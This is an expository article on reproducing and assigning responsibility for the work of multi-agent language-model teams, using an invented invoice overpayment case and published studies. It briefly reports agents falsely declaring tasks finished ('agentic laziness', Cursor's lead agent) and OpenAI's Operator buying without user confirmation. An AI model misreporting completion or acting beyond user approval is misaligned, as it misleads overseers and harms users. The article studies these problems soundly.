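# Reproducibility and accountability of autonomous teams of language-model agents

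## What agent teams are, and what it means to reproduce and answer for their work

An agent team is a group of AI programs, each running on a language model, that divide a task among themselves and carry it out with little human supervision. Such teams write software, investigate questions and prove theorems, and their runs can last for days. A team's work is reproducible if someone could get the same result again from the same starting point. Accountability concerns who must explain the result and bear the consequences when it does damage.

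### From language model to team

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. On its own, the model only produces text; it cannot look up a price or send money.

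Tool calls get around that by having the model write a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a currency converter with an amount and two currency codes. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The harness also supplies the opening instructions and controls when the run ends. An agent is a language model running in this loop of choosing an action, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing again.

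Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an agent. They cite OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. For reproducibility, defining an agent by its loop is more useful, because it shows which parts have to stay the same. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, treats the model and the harness together as the system being tested. On that view, putting a new harness around an unchanged model makes a different agent.

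*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses notation that shows two places where chance enters the agent's loop. At step t, the agent draws an action uₜ from a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The tool then returns an observation oₜ, which is also subject to chance, since the same web search may give different results on different days. Both go into the memory mₜ₊₁, which the agent uses to choose its next action, so any difference at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Getting different results from the same starting conditions is called nondeterminism.

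Teams often divide their work through an orchestrator, an agent or plain script that splits up the task, creates other agents (subagents) and combines their results. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the orchestrator, called the "lead agent", reads a user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. It reads their findings and creates more subagents if needed. A final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. In other teams, the agents work side by side on the same material. For example, the 16 agents in Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) worked on a shared codebase without active human intervention.

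The largest teams are far bigger. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 OpenAI agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The work took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens of output, according to OpenAI figures quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about seven hundred years to read that output.

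A run's trace, sometimes called a transcript or trajectory, is the ordered record of its model outputs, tool calls, tool results and messages between agents. The trace is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### A purchasing team that pays the wrong sum

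In an invented case, a manufacturer in the United States buys sensors from a supplier in Hong Kong. A clerk asks the manufacturer's purchasing team, a group of agents, to check and pay an invoice. The invoice gives the total as "$78,000" without specifying which dollar. The supplier means Hong Kong dollars, so the total is worth about 10,000 US dollars.

The orchestrator creates a price checker, a contract reader and a payment agent. At step 12, counting every agent's steps, the price checker mistakes the figure for US dollars. At step 15 the orchestrator accepts it. At step 40 the payment agent, following its instructions exactly, sends the supplier 78,000 US dollars, about 68,000 too much.

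Several people and companies were involved in this payment. A developer builds the model or the agent software. Here there are two developers, one that trained the model and another that sells the purchasing program. The operator, which EU law calls the "deployer", configures and runs the agents for a purpose. Here the operator is the manufacturer. The user is whoever gives the agents the task, in this case the clerk, who works for the operator but did not choose the model, write the standing instructions or set the payment limit. The handovers from the clerk to the orchestrator and then to the payment agent form a delegation chain.

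### Four meanings of "reproducible"

The next morning the finance manager orders a rerun, which means starting the same task again with live models and tools, and ideally a dummy bank account. This time the team pays 10,000 US dollars. Whether the manager has failed to reproduce the run depends on the meaning of "reproduce", which people use in at least four ways.

The most literal kind of reproduction is identical text, where the same input gives the same output, token for token. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for agents to carry explicit promises about reproducibility, calls this "full" reproducibility. The test is to regenerate an output from the same context and the same seed, the number that starts the random draws. The proposal cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which over 98% of tokens matched when outputs were regenerated under fixed sampling settings. *How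 Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whole runs under ordinary settings. Six models repeated 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, and fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly.

Checking for identical text is a good way to tell whether a provider is serving the model it promised or whether a software update changed anything. It is a poor test of agents' conduct, because two sentences can give the same price in different words. But a looser standard could let a substitute model pass. For prose, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* would accept a character-match score as low as 0.10, but it reports that outputs from different providers' models score 0.114 on average.

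An operator usually cares more about what the agents did than how they phrased it, and so may ask for the same sequence of actions. The operator must then choose whether to compare the names of the tools, their order, their arguments or the results they returned. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives a case in which this choice matters. An agent handled a synthetic record containing a negative trade price three times and decided on quarantine each time, but it called a tool to escalate the matter to a human in only one run. Other runs used the same tools in the same order but led to different decisions.

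The manager's rerun may well have used the same tools in the same order as the original and differed only in one argument, the currency code. A comparison of tool names would then show a perfect match. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, but unlike a wrong currency, most of the differences in those tasks were harmless, such as "Alice" instead of "alice" in a search that ignores capitals.

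Repeating the sequence of actions is useful for testing and for auditing whether required checks took place. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) value it for compliance work but accept that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. It may also be undesirable in research, where Anthropic found that agents with identical starting points can take quite different and equally valid paths.

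Reproducibility can also mean getting the same distribution of outcomes over many runs. Individual runs may differ, but a team that pays 97 of 100 invoices correctly this month, for example, should do about as well next month. An operator needs to know this success rate to decide whether to give the team access to a bank account, or whether a new version is better than the old one. Even a decent rate can disappoint in daily use. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

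An average also hides the pattern of failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. If the purchasing team misreads every Hong Kong invoice, one rule fixes the problem. But if it misreads three in a hundred invoices at random, the manager's rerun was likely to succeed anyway, and its success doesn't help explain the payment that went wrong.

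For that, the manager needs a faithful replay of the recorded run. In a replay, the harness runs again but receives the recorded results instead of live ones, up to a point the investigator chooses. The price checker then misreads the currency every time, because the misreading is in the record. (Khatchadourian also uses "replay" for runs with live tools.) *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, explains why replays should be distinguished from live re-runs. Hosted models drift, so "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment".

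A replay can fail even when the run's declared settings are restored. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated environment for testing agents. Of these, 42 passed their checks with the declared settings restored, and 68 passed when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. A replay that passes such checks is useful for finding where a run went wrong and showing it to others, but it doesn't measure how often the same thing would happen again.

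### Why long runs rarely repeat

The longer a run is, the less likely a rerun is to repeat all of it. Suppose each step of a rerun matches the original with probability 0.99, regardless of whether the other steps match. The chance that all n steps match is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 67% for the 40-step purchasing run and about 13% for a 200-step run. For a 200-step run to have a 90% chance of repeating in full, each step would have to match with probability of about 0.9995.

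Treating steps as independent is a simplification, and it misleads mostly about what happens after the first mismatch. Under that assumption, a 200-step rerun would differ from the original in two places on average and match it everywhere else. In practice, each result affects an agent's next choice, and Anthropic reports that one failed step can send agents onto entirely different trajectories. The 13% chance of a complete match can still be correct. It is the product of the chances that each step matches given that all the earlier ones did, so if every one of those chances is 0.99, the answer is still 13%, however far the other reruns diverge.

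The weaker assumption is that every step in every task has the same probability of repeating. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps, which suggests that early choices are less likely to repeat. But those runs were short, averaging three tool calls even on the hard tasks, so they had few later steps at which to diverge. Differences between tasks can also change the result substantially. If steps repeat with probability 0.999 on half of all tasks and 0.981 on the other half, the average is still 0.99, but about 42% of 200-step runs repeat in full. The 13% figure therefore illustrates the effect of run length and is not a forecast for a particular team.

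### Causing a harm, answering for it and paying for it

Suppose the manager does get a faithful replay and sees the price checker's misreading at step 12. The price checker helped cause the overpayment, which would not have happened without that mistake. But so did the orchestrator, since a check at step 15 would have caught the error, and so did whoever at the company allowed the payment agent to send such a sum without a human's approval. Failure attribution, the work of identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, therefore needs a rule for choosing among several causes.

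Accountability means having to explain an action and bear its consequences. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has no salary or reputation to lose, so the consequences fall on people and companies, including some who took no part in the run. The manufacturer's finance director may have to answer to the board for a payment she had never heard of. Liability is narrower. It is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or face a penalty, on terms that depend on statute and contract. If the supplier returns the money the same afternoon, there may be nothing left to compensate, but the director still has to explain the payment.

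Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent (the name is unrelated to "operator" as used here), made a purchase without the user's confirmation. OpenAI had both built and run the agent, so few parties could be blamed. The purchasing team, by contrast, has two developers, an operator and a user, and most of them can plausibly blame someone else. The software vendor can point out that the standing instructions didn't mention foreign currencies. The manufacturer can reply that a program sold for reading invoices should recognize Hong Kong dollars, and the model's developer can argue that the orchestrator could have caught the error at step 15.

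The trace could settle such a dispute, but this gets harder as teams grow. Qi and colleagues describe how a local error spreads through rounds of interaction until the responsible agent and the decisive step are difficult to find. Anyone with a complete trace can see that the price checker misread the currency at step 12 without running anything, so Yagubyan's claim that reproducing a failure is a prerequisite for finding its root cause is a little strong. But to show that the misreading caused the overpayment, an investigator would want to replay the run up to that step, correct the currency and see what the team does next. If the investigator can't do that, blaming the price checker is still a guess, and its developer can respond with a rerun in which it got the currency right.

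## Creating, directing and stopping agents during a run

During the run, after the clerk had handed over the task, the orchestrator created the price checker that misread the invoice. It chose the checker's model and what the checker could read, and it received the checker's report. Any of those choices could have led to the overpayment or prevented it, and the orchestrator may choose differently in a rerun.

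### What goes into a subagent

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a set of test tasks for orchestrators, give a formal definition of such a team, which they call an agent swarm. For a task x, they write it as

S(x) = (o, H, Πₒ, Πₕ, U, B)

Here o is the orchestrator and H is the set of configurations it can give its subagents. Πₒ is the policy the orchestrator uses to choose its actions, and Πₕ is the policy subagents use to carry out their work. U contains the tools and outside systems the team can use. B is the budget, which may limit steps, agents, waiting time or money.

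At each step t, the orchestrator observes the state of the run, sₜ, and draws an action from Πₒ(· | sₜ). If the action is to create an agent, the orchestrator must also specify the new agent's configuration:

φᵢ = (rᵢ, mᵢ, τᵢ, cᵢ)

The four entries are the agent's role description, its model, its tools (a selection from U) and its local context, which is the text it starts with, including its subtask. The number of agents running at step t is ρₜ. Gao and colleagues use the term "swarm behavior" when ρₜ exceeds one at some stage and the task has parts that benefit from parallel work.

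The price checker might have had the role "confirm the invoice total", a small and cheap model, a document reader and a currency converter as tools, and the text of the invoice as context. If the orchestrator had left the supplier's Hong Kong address out of that context, the price checker would have had little evidence that "$78,000" might not mean US dollars, and much of the blame for step 12 would move to the orchestrator.

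In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same four settings (instruction, context, tools and model) and tested how much the context matters. They varied only what the orchestrator passed on to subagents for 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Subagents that received only their instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those that inherited the orchestrator's whole history also got a lot of irrelevant material. Subagents did best when the orchestrator selected their context. The reported averages are 86% with only the instruction, 84% with the whole history and 96% with selected context, but the results by difficulty level imply 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, the advantage comes from a handful of questions.

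### Budget, report and end

The orchestrator that Ruan and colleagues built has only two actions. It can delegate, which creates a subagent with the chosen settings, or finish, which returns the final answer. They allow it ten attempts and give each subagent 50 steps, so the subagents can take at most 500 steps in total. A subagent sends back a short summary, any files or references it produced, and any error messages.

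Short reports keep unneeded detail out of the orchestrator's context, but they leave out evidence. If the price checker reported "78,000 US dollars, correct", the orchestrator could not tell from the report that the invoice never specified which dollar. To catch the error at step 15, the orchestrator would have had to open the invoice or ask the price checker how it knew the currency.

A subagent stops when it reports, fails, runs out of budget or receives an order to stop. Ending the whole run is harder, because something has to judge that the work is complete. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create an agent, which agent to give a subtask, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works with a cutoff of May 2026, Zhang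 found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

Prompts and hard limits largely determine how agents are created, directed and stopped during a run. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the model run as many or as few subagents as it finds useful, up to 15 at once, and tells it to continue until the user interrupts or it reaches its usage limits. Two users with the same prompt but different subscriptions would get runs of different lengths. Without such an instruction, an agent may stop too early. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes "agentic laziness", where the model completes only part of a task, such as 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and declares the job done.

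### Who decides which agents to create

In the simplest arrangement, people design the team before the run. They write the roles, choose the tools and decide who reports to whom, so every run has the same list of agents. Gao and colleagues consider such teams relatively easy to control and analyze, but hard to extend to new kinds of task. Ruan and colleagues argue that no fixed set of specialists can cover every subtask, and that designing such a set takes a lot of human work. If the purchasing program's vendor had fixed three roles in advance, for prices, contracts and payments, a question about currency might have belonged to none of them.

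A system can fix the types of agent but let the model decide how many of each to create. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, does this with a planner, an explorer that only reads, and a coder that writes files and runs commands. Its instructions suggest, for example, running three coders in parallel for three independent monthly summaries.

An orchestrator that decides turn by turn has more freedom because it reads each result before choosing what to do next. If the contract reader finds a price in Hong Kong dollars, the orchestrator can create a currency checker that nobody had planned. The drawback is that every result goes into the orchestrator's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In a long run, the harness has to summarize older material to make room. Anthropic warns that each summary loses something, including instructions of the form "don't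 do X", so the orchestrator could lose the payment limit.

The newest of the three arrangements puts the plan in a program. In May 2026, Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code, its coding agent. The model writes a script in JavaScript, and a separate program, the runtime, executes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and only the final answer enters the model's context. This allows much larger teams. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used workflows to port the software project Bun from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code. The port took eleven days from first commit to merge.

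A script applies the same rule for creating agents in every run, but the rule can still produce different agents. In a sample script in the documentation, one agent lists the files in a folder and the script then starts an auditor for each listed file. If the first agent omits a file, the script never creates an auditor for it. A purchasing script that starts one checker for each problem found in an invoice would have the same weakness, since an agent still has to detect the problem.

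The runtime sets firm limits. By default, up to 16 agents can run at once, or fewer on a computer with fewer processors available, and the user can set this limit to any number from 1 to 256. A run can create at most 1,000 agents in total. The runtime also rejects any list of more than 4,096 items in a single call, because shortening the list would silently drop work. Other controls are advisory and don't stop the run. Under the usual default, the model is told to aim for fewer than ten agents, and a warning appears when a run schedules more than 25.

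### What a workflow repeats after an interruption

When a user relaunches a stopped workflow, the runtime goes through the agents in the order they first started. Completed agents return their saved results, and agents that were still running start again. But once the runtime reaches an agent that failed or whose prompt has changed, it reruns that agent and every later one, even those that had finished. In Anthropic's example, a script starts agents A, B, C and D, and B fails. On relaunch, A returns its saved result, and B, C and D run again.

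A relaunch thus replays saved results up to the first failed or changed agent, then reruns the rest live. For the replay to work, the runtime blocks the script from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, since either could change which agents it creates. The saved results belong to the session, so the workflow starts over in a new session. A user can also save the script as a command and run it later, which repeats the plan with live agents.

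For a code review, running C and D twice wastes money. For the purchasing team, it could pay the supplier twice if D is the payment agent and had already sent the money. There is a similar danger when an agent stops producing output. The runtime restarts it automatically, up to five times, without the earlier attempt's transcript and without undoing any changes to files. If a payment agent stalled after making a transfer but before reporting it, the restarted agent would have no record of the transfer, so the payment tool would need its own protection against duplicates.

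Failures can also disappear from the result. If an agent in a parallel group fails permanently, the script receives an empty value instead of that agent's report and continues. The sample script removes these empty values before returning its findings, so the user would see a list of audited files with one missing.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to create agents

Most models can create subagents if the harness gives them a tool for it and a prompt that explains when to use it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model specifically to create subagents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

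The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that training changed only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as facts about the outside world, like web search results. The subagents were frozen because the final score is a poor guide to what each one should change. An answer can be correct even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* credits the design with "clear accountability". That is true in the narrow sense that any improvement must come from the orchestrator, but it doesn't help to find out which subagent caused a particular run to fail.

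For a task x and solution y, the reward had three terms:

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The performance term, r_perf, scores the solution. Used alone, it left the orchestrator prone to "serial collapse", where it does everything with a single agent. The parallelism term, r_parallel, therefore rewards the creation of subagents. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator earns rewards only for good solutions.

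Moonshot also needed a way to charge the orchestrator for time. Counting every agent's steps would penalize parallel work, so the company counted "critical steps". It divided a run into stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ )

S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one. S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number subagent i takes, and only the largest counts, because the stage lasts until the slowest subagent finishes. Splitting a task into more pieces therefore shortens the stage only if it shortens the longest piece.

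The same calculation can be done with time measured in minutes. If a run has ten subtasks of six minutes each, with three minutes of planning before them and five minutes of merging after, one agent working alone needs 3 + 60 + 5 = 68 minutes. If five subagents can run at a time, the subtasks take two rounds, and the run lasts 3 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 20 minutes. Ten subagents at a time would reduce it to 14 minutes, and more agents would save no more time unless the orchestrator could split the subtasks again. If one of the ten subtasks takes 18 minutes, and the orchestrator waits for each group of five to finish before starting the next, the run lasts 32 minutes instead of 20.

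*Kimi K2.5* reports that its swarm cut the time for broad web searches by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. The combined score for accuracy and completeness of the items found rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The help page describes the swarm as "approximately 4.5× faster" for tasks in general, but its own figures don't support that. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts online, critical steps fell by about 40%, a factor of roughly 1.7.

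The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, gave a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These are the company's figures for what the product can do, and Zhang does not take them as evidence of how the model was trained. Kimi K3 followed in July, and Moonshot AI now runs the swarm on it with the same limit of 300 subagents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the most recent version in October, which is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

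Imitation is a cheaper way to teach delegation. *SearchSwarm* (2026) uses a harness to guide a model through splitting up a question, briefing subagents and combining their findings with citations, then trains a smaller model on the records of those runs. Ruan and colleagues similarly trained an orchestrator of eight billion parameters on 2,000 recorded runs. Its accuracy on GAIA rose from 57% to 68%, but it also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost of a task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. An operator who installs a retrained orchestrator may therefore get a different number of agents from the same instructions and pay more for each task.

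### What SwarmBench found

The benchmark from Gao and colleagues has eight tasks with 50 samples each. Three tasks mainly test how well an orchestrator divides the work: solving hard mathematics problems, downloading the right files from a site full of near-duplicates, and answering questions about two dozen or more long documents. Three test how well it chooses a subagent for each part: reviewing a research paper from several angles, diagnosing a computer failure, and hunting for treasure on a hidden map. The last two, writing a survey article and filling in a table from web searches, test how well it combines the subagents' results.

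Ten models took turns as orchestrator, with subagents from a shared pool of six smaller models. To keep the orchestrators from answering from their own knowledge, the researchers withheld the tasks' tools and part of the material from them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, and came first on six tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on failure diagnosis and the treasure hunt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the scores are a better guide to which parts of the job are hard than to what orchestrators can do now.

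The best single agent averaged 24.4, but the single agents were all models from the smaller pool, so the gap reflects the choice of models as much as teamwork. A fairer test used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as an orchestrator and alone, with the same budget. On the survey articles, the extra money raised the lone agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on long documents and web searches, but not on failure diagnosis. On the download task, in the main results, Haiku scored 34.3 as an orchestrator and 40.1 alone, so a team with a weak orchestrator can do worse than a single agent.

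Combining results was the weakest of the three skills overall. Gao and colleagues had a language model read the traces and score each orchestrator on dividing, delegating and combining. Its scores agreed fairly well with a human's, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. But according to the scoring instructions, combining happens inside the model's reasoning rather than as a visible action, so the judge has to infer it from what the orchestrator does next. The finding fits the purchasing example, where the orchestrator created an agent to check the price but mistakenly accepted its answer.

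Running more agents in parallel did not always produce a greater speedup. The researchers measured the average number of subagents running at once and the "parallelism gain", which is the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the run's actual duration. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, as expected from its training, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number of subagents.

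The gain measures how much the agents' work overlaps, which differs from speed. In the ten-subtask example it is 68 ÷ 20, or 3.4. If the orchestrator needlessly had every subtask done twice, with ten subagents running at a time, the run would still take 20 minutes, but the gain would rise to 6.4 and the bill would nearly double. Operators can measure speed by comparing the run's finishing time with that of a single agent on the same task.

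The researchers also tried giving orchestrators notes from earlier runs, which included general workflows, small tricks and descriptions of what each model in the pool was good at. GPT-5.4 improved on all four tasks tested, most on failure diagnosis (from 10.0 to 16.4) and survey articles (from 48.2 to 54.7). Removing the model descriptions reduced performance the most, which suggests that orchestrators often don't know which model to choose. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may be familiarity with the test. Notes from the wrong task could also lower scores. Haiku's score on web searches fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it received notes about long documents. A team that keeps such notes will also start each run with slightly different information, even if nobody has changed its model or instructions.

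### The list of agents is part of the result

If a team is fixed in advance, an investigator can name every agent before the run starts. When an orchestrator creates agents during the run, the list of agents is an output, like the payment, and can differ between two runs of the same task. Another rerun of the Hong Kong invoice might include a currency checker, and it might have no price checker because the orchestrator gave that job to the contract reader. The finance manager would then have nothing to compare the faulty price checker with, and step 12 of one run need not correspond to step 12 of the other. The manager can better compare the runs by starting with the orchestrator's decisions and finding the first point at which it created a different agent or gave one different settings.

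Similar scores across runs don't show that each run used the same agents. Gao and colleagues ran some of their tests five times and report standard deviations of no more than 1.6 points, but the agents could have been different each time.

The list has to come from a record made during the run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the instructions or even from a saved script. In Claude Code, for instance, an organization can block certain models, and if a script requests a blocked model for an agent, the agent runs on a substitute. For each agent, the record needs to show what created it, its four settings in full, the model that actually ran, how many attempts it took and how it ended. Zhang has published a data format for such traces that records creating an agent, delegating to it, combining results and stopping as events, alongside tool calls. Even with a complete list, an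 investigator can't explain why the orchestrator didn't create a currency checker without seeing what the orchestrator had in its context when it made its choices.

Dynamic creation also changes who chose the agent that sent the money. In a fixed team, someone at the software vendor wrote the payment agent's role and can explain it. An orchestrator working turn by turn writes that role itself, possibly seconds before the transfer. The people involved have approved at most general rules, such as which permissions it may pass on. If the orchestrator writes a script instead, a person has a chance to review it before it runs. Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and the script before a workflow starts, but in automatic mode it prompts only the first time, and in non-interactive runs it never does. If the manufacturer had run its purchasing team that way, the clerk could truthfully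 say that no one had shown her a payment agent, and only the record of the run would reveal what had created it and with what instructions.

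## Coordinating agents that share files and tools

Two runs can differ even if the orchestrator creates the same agents with the same settings in both. A single agent normally takes one step at a time, so its actions happen in the order it chose. Parallel agents each keep their own order, but how their steps interleave depends on server load and how long each model and tool takes to respond. The instructions don't specify these conditions, which vary from run to run.

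### Counting the possible orders

Suppose agents A and B take five steps each. An interleaving is one way of merging the two sequences without changing the order within either. Once A's five steps have their places among the ten, B's steps fill the rest, so the number of interleavings is

10! / (5! · 5!) = 252

A third agent with five steps raises it to 15! / (5! · 5! · 5!) = 756,756.

Many of these orders lead to the same result, because the order of two steps matters only if both touch the same thing and at least one changes it. Suppose A reads a shared file at its first step and writes a conclusion from it at its fifth, and B changes the file at its third. In 21 of the 252 orders, B changes the file before A reads it, and in another 21, B changes it after A has written its conclusion. In the other 210, or 83%, A's conclusion is based on an outdated file. If A waited until its fourth step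 to read the file, this would happen in only 45 orders, or 18%.

In practice, some orderings of agents' reads and writes are more likely than others, and the timing of language models tends to make conflicts more likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds. An agent therefore spends most of the time between reading a file and writing to it thinking, and other agents can change the file repeatedly during that time.

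The purchasing team could have this problem if its agents shared a record of the invoice. The payment agent reads "78,000 US dollars" and starts preparing the transfer. Twenty seconds later, the contract reader corrects the currency to Hong Kong dollars, too late to stop the payment. In a rerun, the contract reader's model might answer half a minute sooner, and the team would pay the right sum.

### Locks, version checks and hierarchies

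Database engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades, and agent teams have borrowed their two main methods. The first is a lock, which reserves a file or task for one agent and makes the others wait. Locks prevent conflicts before agents waste work on them. However, the wait is long when the agent holding the lock has to reason before acting, and locks sometimes cause a deadlock, in which two agents each wait for something the other has locked.

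Under optimistic concurrency control, agents read shared data without waiting for one another. If the data has changed since an agent read it, that agent's write fails, and it has to read the data again and redo its work, which takes another round of reasoning. This method therefore suits teams whose agents rarely make conflicting edits.

Neither method can determine the right order for the agents' actions. If the payment agent locks the invoice record first, the contract reader can't correct it until the money has gone. Optimistic control would work better here only if the harness checked the record's version just before the transfer, as well as before any change to the record.

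A planner-worker hierarchy can deal with this by having one agent, the planner, decide that the contract check comes before the payment. The planner can also give workers tasks that don't overlap, which reduces conflicts. But it has to foresee the overlaps, and it can become a bottleneck.

Teams often combine these methods with separate copies of the files, which agents merge when they finish. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a coding system, in which a single agent scored 57.2%. Multiple agents scored 55.5% when they shared one workspace and 63.3% when they worked in separate copies.

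### Cursor's experiments

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried all three approaches on large software projects. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that the first version gave all agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed a task, using a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

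Cursor then switched to optimistic control. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy. The locking version also had no hierarchy, so the experiment is only weak evidence against optimistic control in a team where a planner assigns the tasks.

In the third version, planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. The agents worked for close to a week on building a web browser, writing over a million lines of code, and for more than three weeks on moving Cursor's own product from one web framework to another. Hundreds of workers sent changes to the same branch of the code with few conflicts.

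Cursor kept changing the design after that. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, so Cursor gave planning and supervision to a single lead agent. That agent had too many jobs at once and began to pause at random and declare the work finished before it was. In the final design, planners do no coding and can create subplanners for parts of the project, while each worker has its own copy of the code and sends back one report. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an "integrator" that checked work before merging, because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it.

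Cursor also stopped requiring every saved set of changes to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with one another's work. Lin describes a small and steady error rate without the rule, which a final clean-up pass can deal with before release. This approach is sensible for code, which agents can repair later, but a purchasing team can't always reverse a payment.

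Lin doesn't report the error rate, the throughput under optimistic control, or the results of repeated runs with the same instructions, models and harness. Cursor changed its instructions and models during the project, so even the comparison between locks and a hierarchy doesn't isolate the effect of the coordination method. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin attributes this to poor instructions, which may be right, but the same instructions might have led to a better architecture on another run.

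The quality of the result is also hard to judge. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying the browser "kind of works", and describes the project as buggy, incomplete and expensive.

### Anthropic's compiler project

The 16 agents that built a C compiler for Anthropic worked without a planner or a judge. (A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run.) Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and usually picked what seemed the obvious next problem. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder in Git, a system that tracks versions of code. Git rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another.

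This lock used an optimistic check and covered only tasks, so agents with different tasks could still change the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, though the agents could generally resolve them.

The team worked for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Its 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, though it uses GCC, an established compiler, for one small part.

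While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But the kernel was a single enormous task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, got the agents making progress again by changing the test. The new harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files, and if it broke, the harness could recompile some of that share with GCC to narrow the search. Agents now found different bugs in different files. Once the compiler could handle every file this way, they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

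Carlini reports how many sessions, tokens and dollars the project used, but not how many merges conflicted or how much work agents lost to one another. There is no single-agent run for comparison and no second run with the same model and prompt. A second run would almost certainly produce different code, and it is unknown whether that code would again pass 99% of most compiler test suites at about the same cost.

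The lack of repeat runs also matters because Carlini uses the project to compare models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. That difference is probably too large to be luck, but a smaller one could be.

### The same conflicts under different methods

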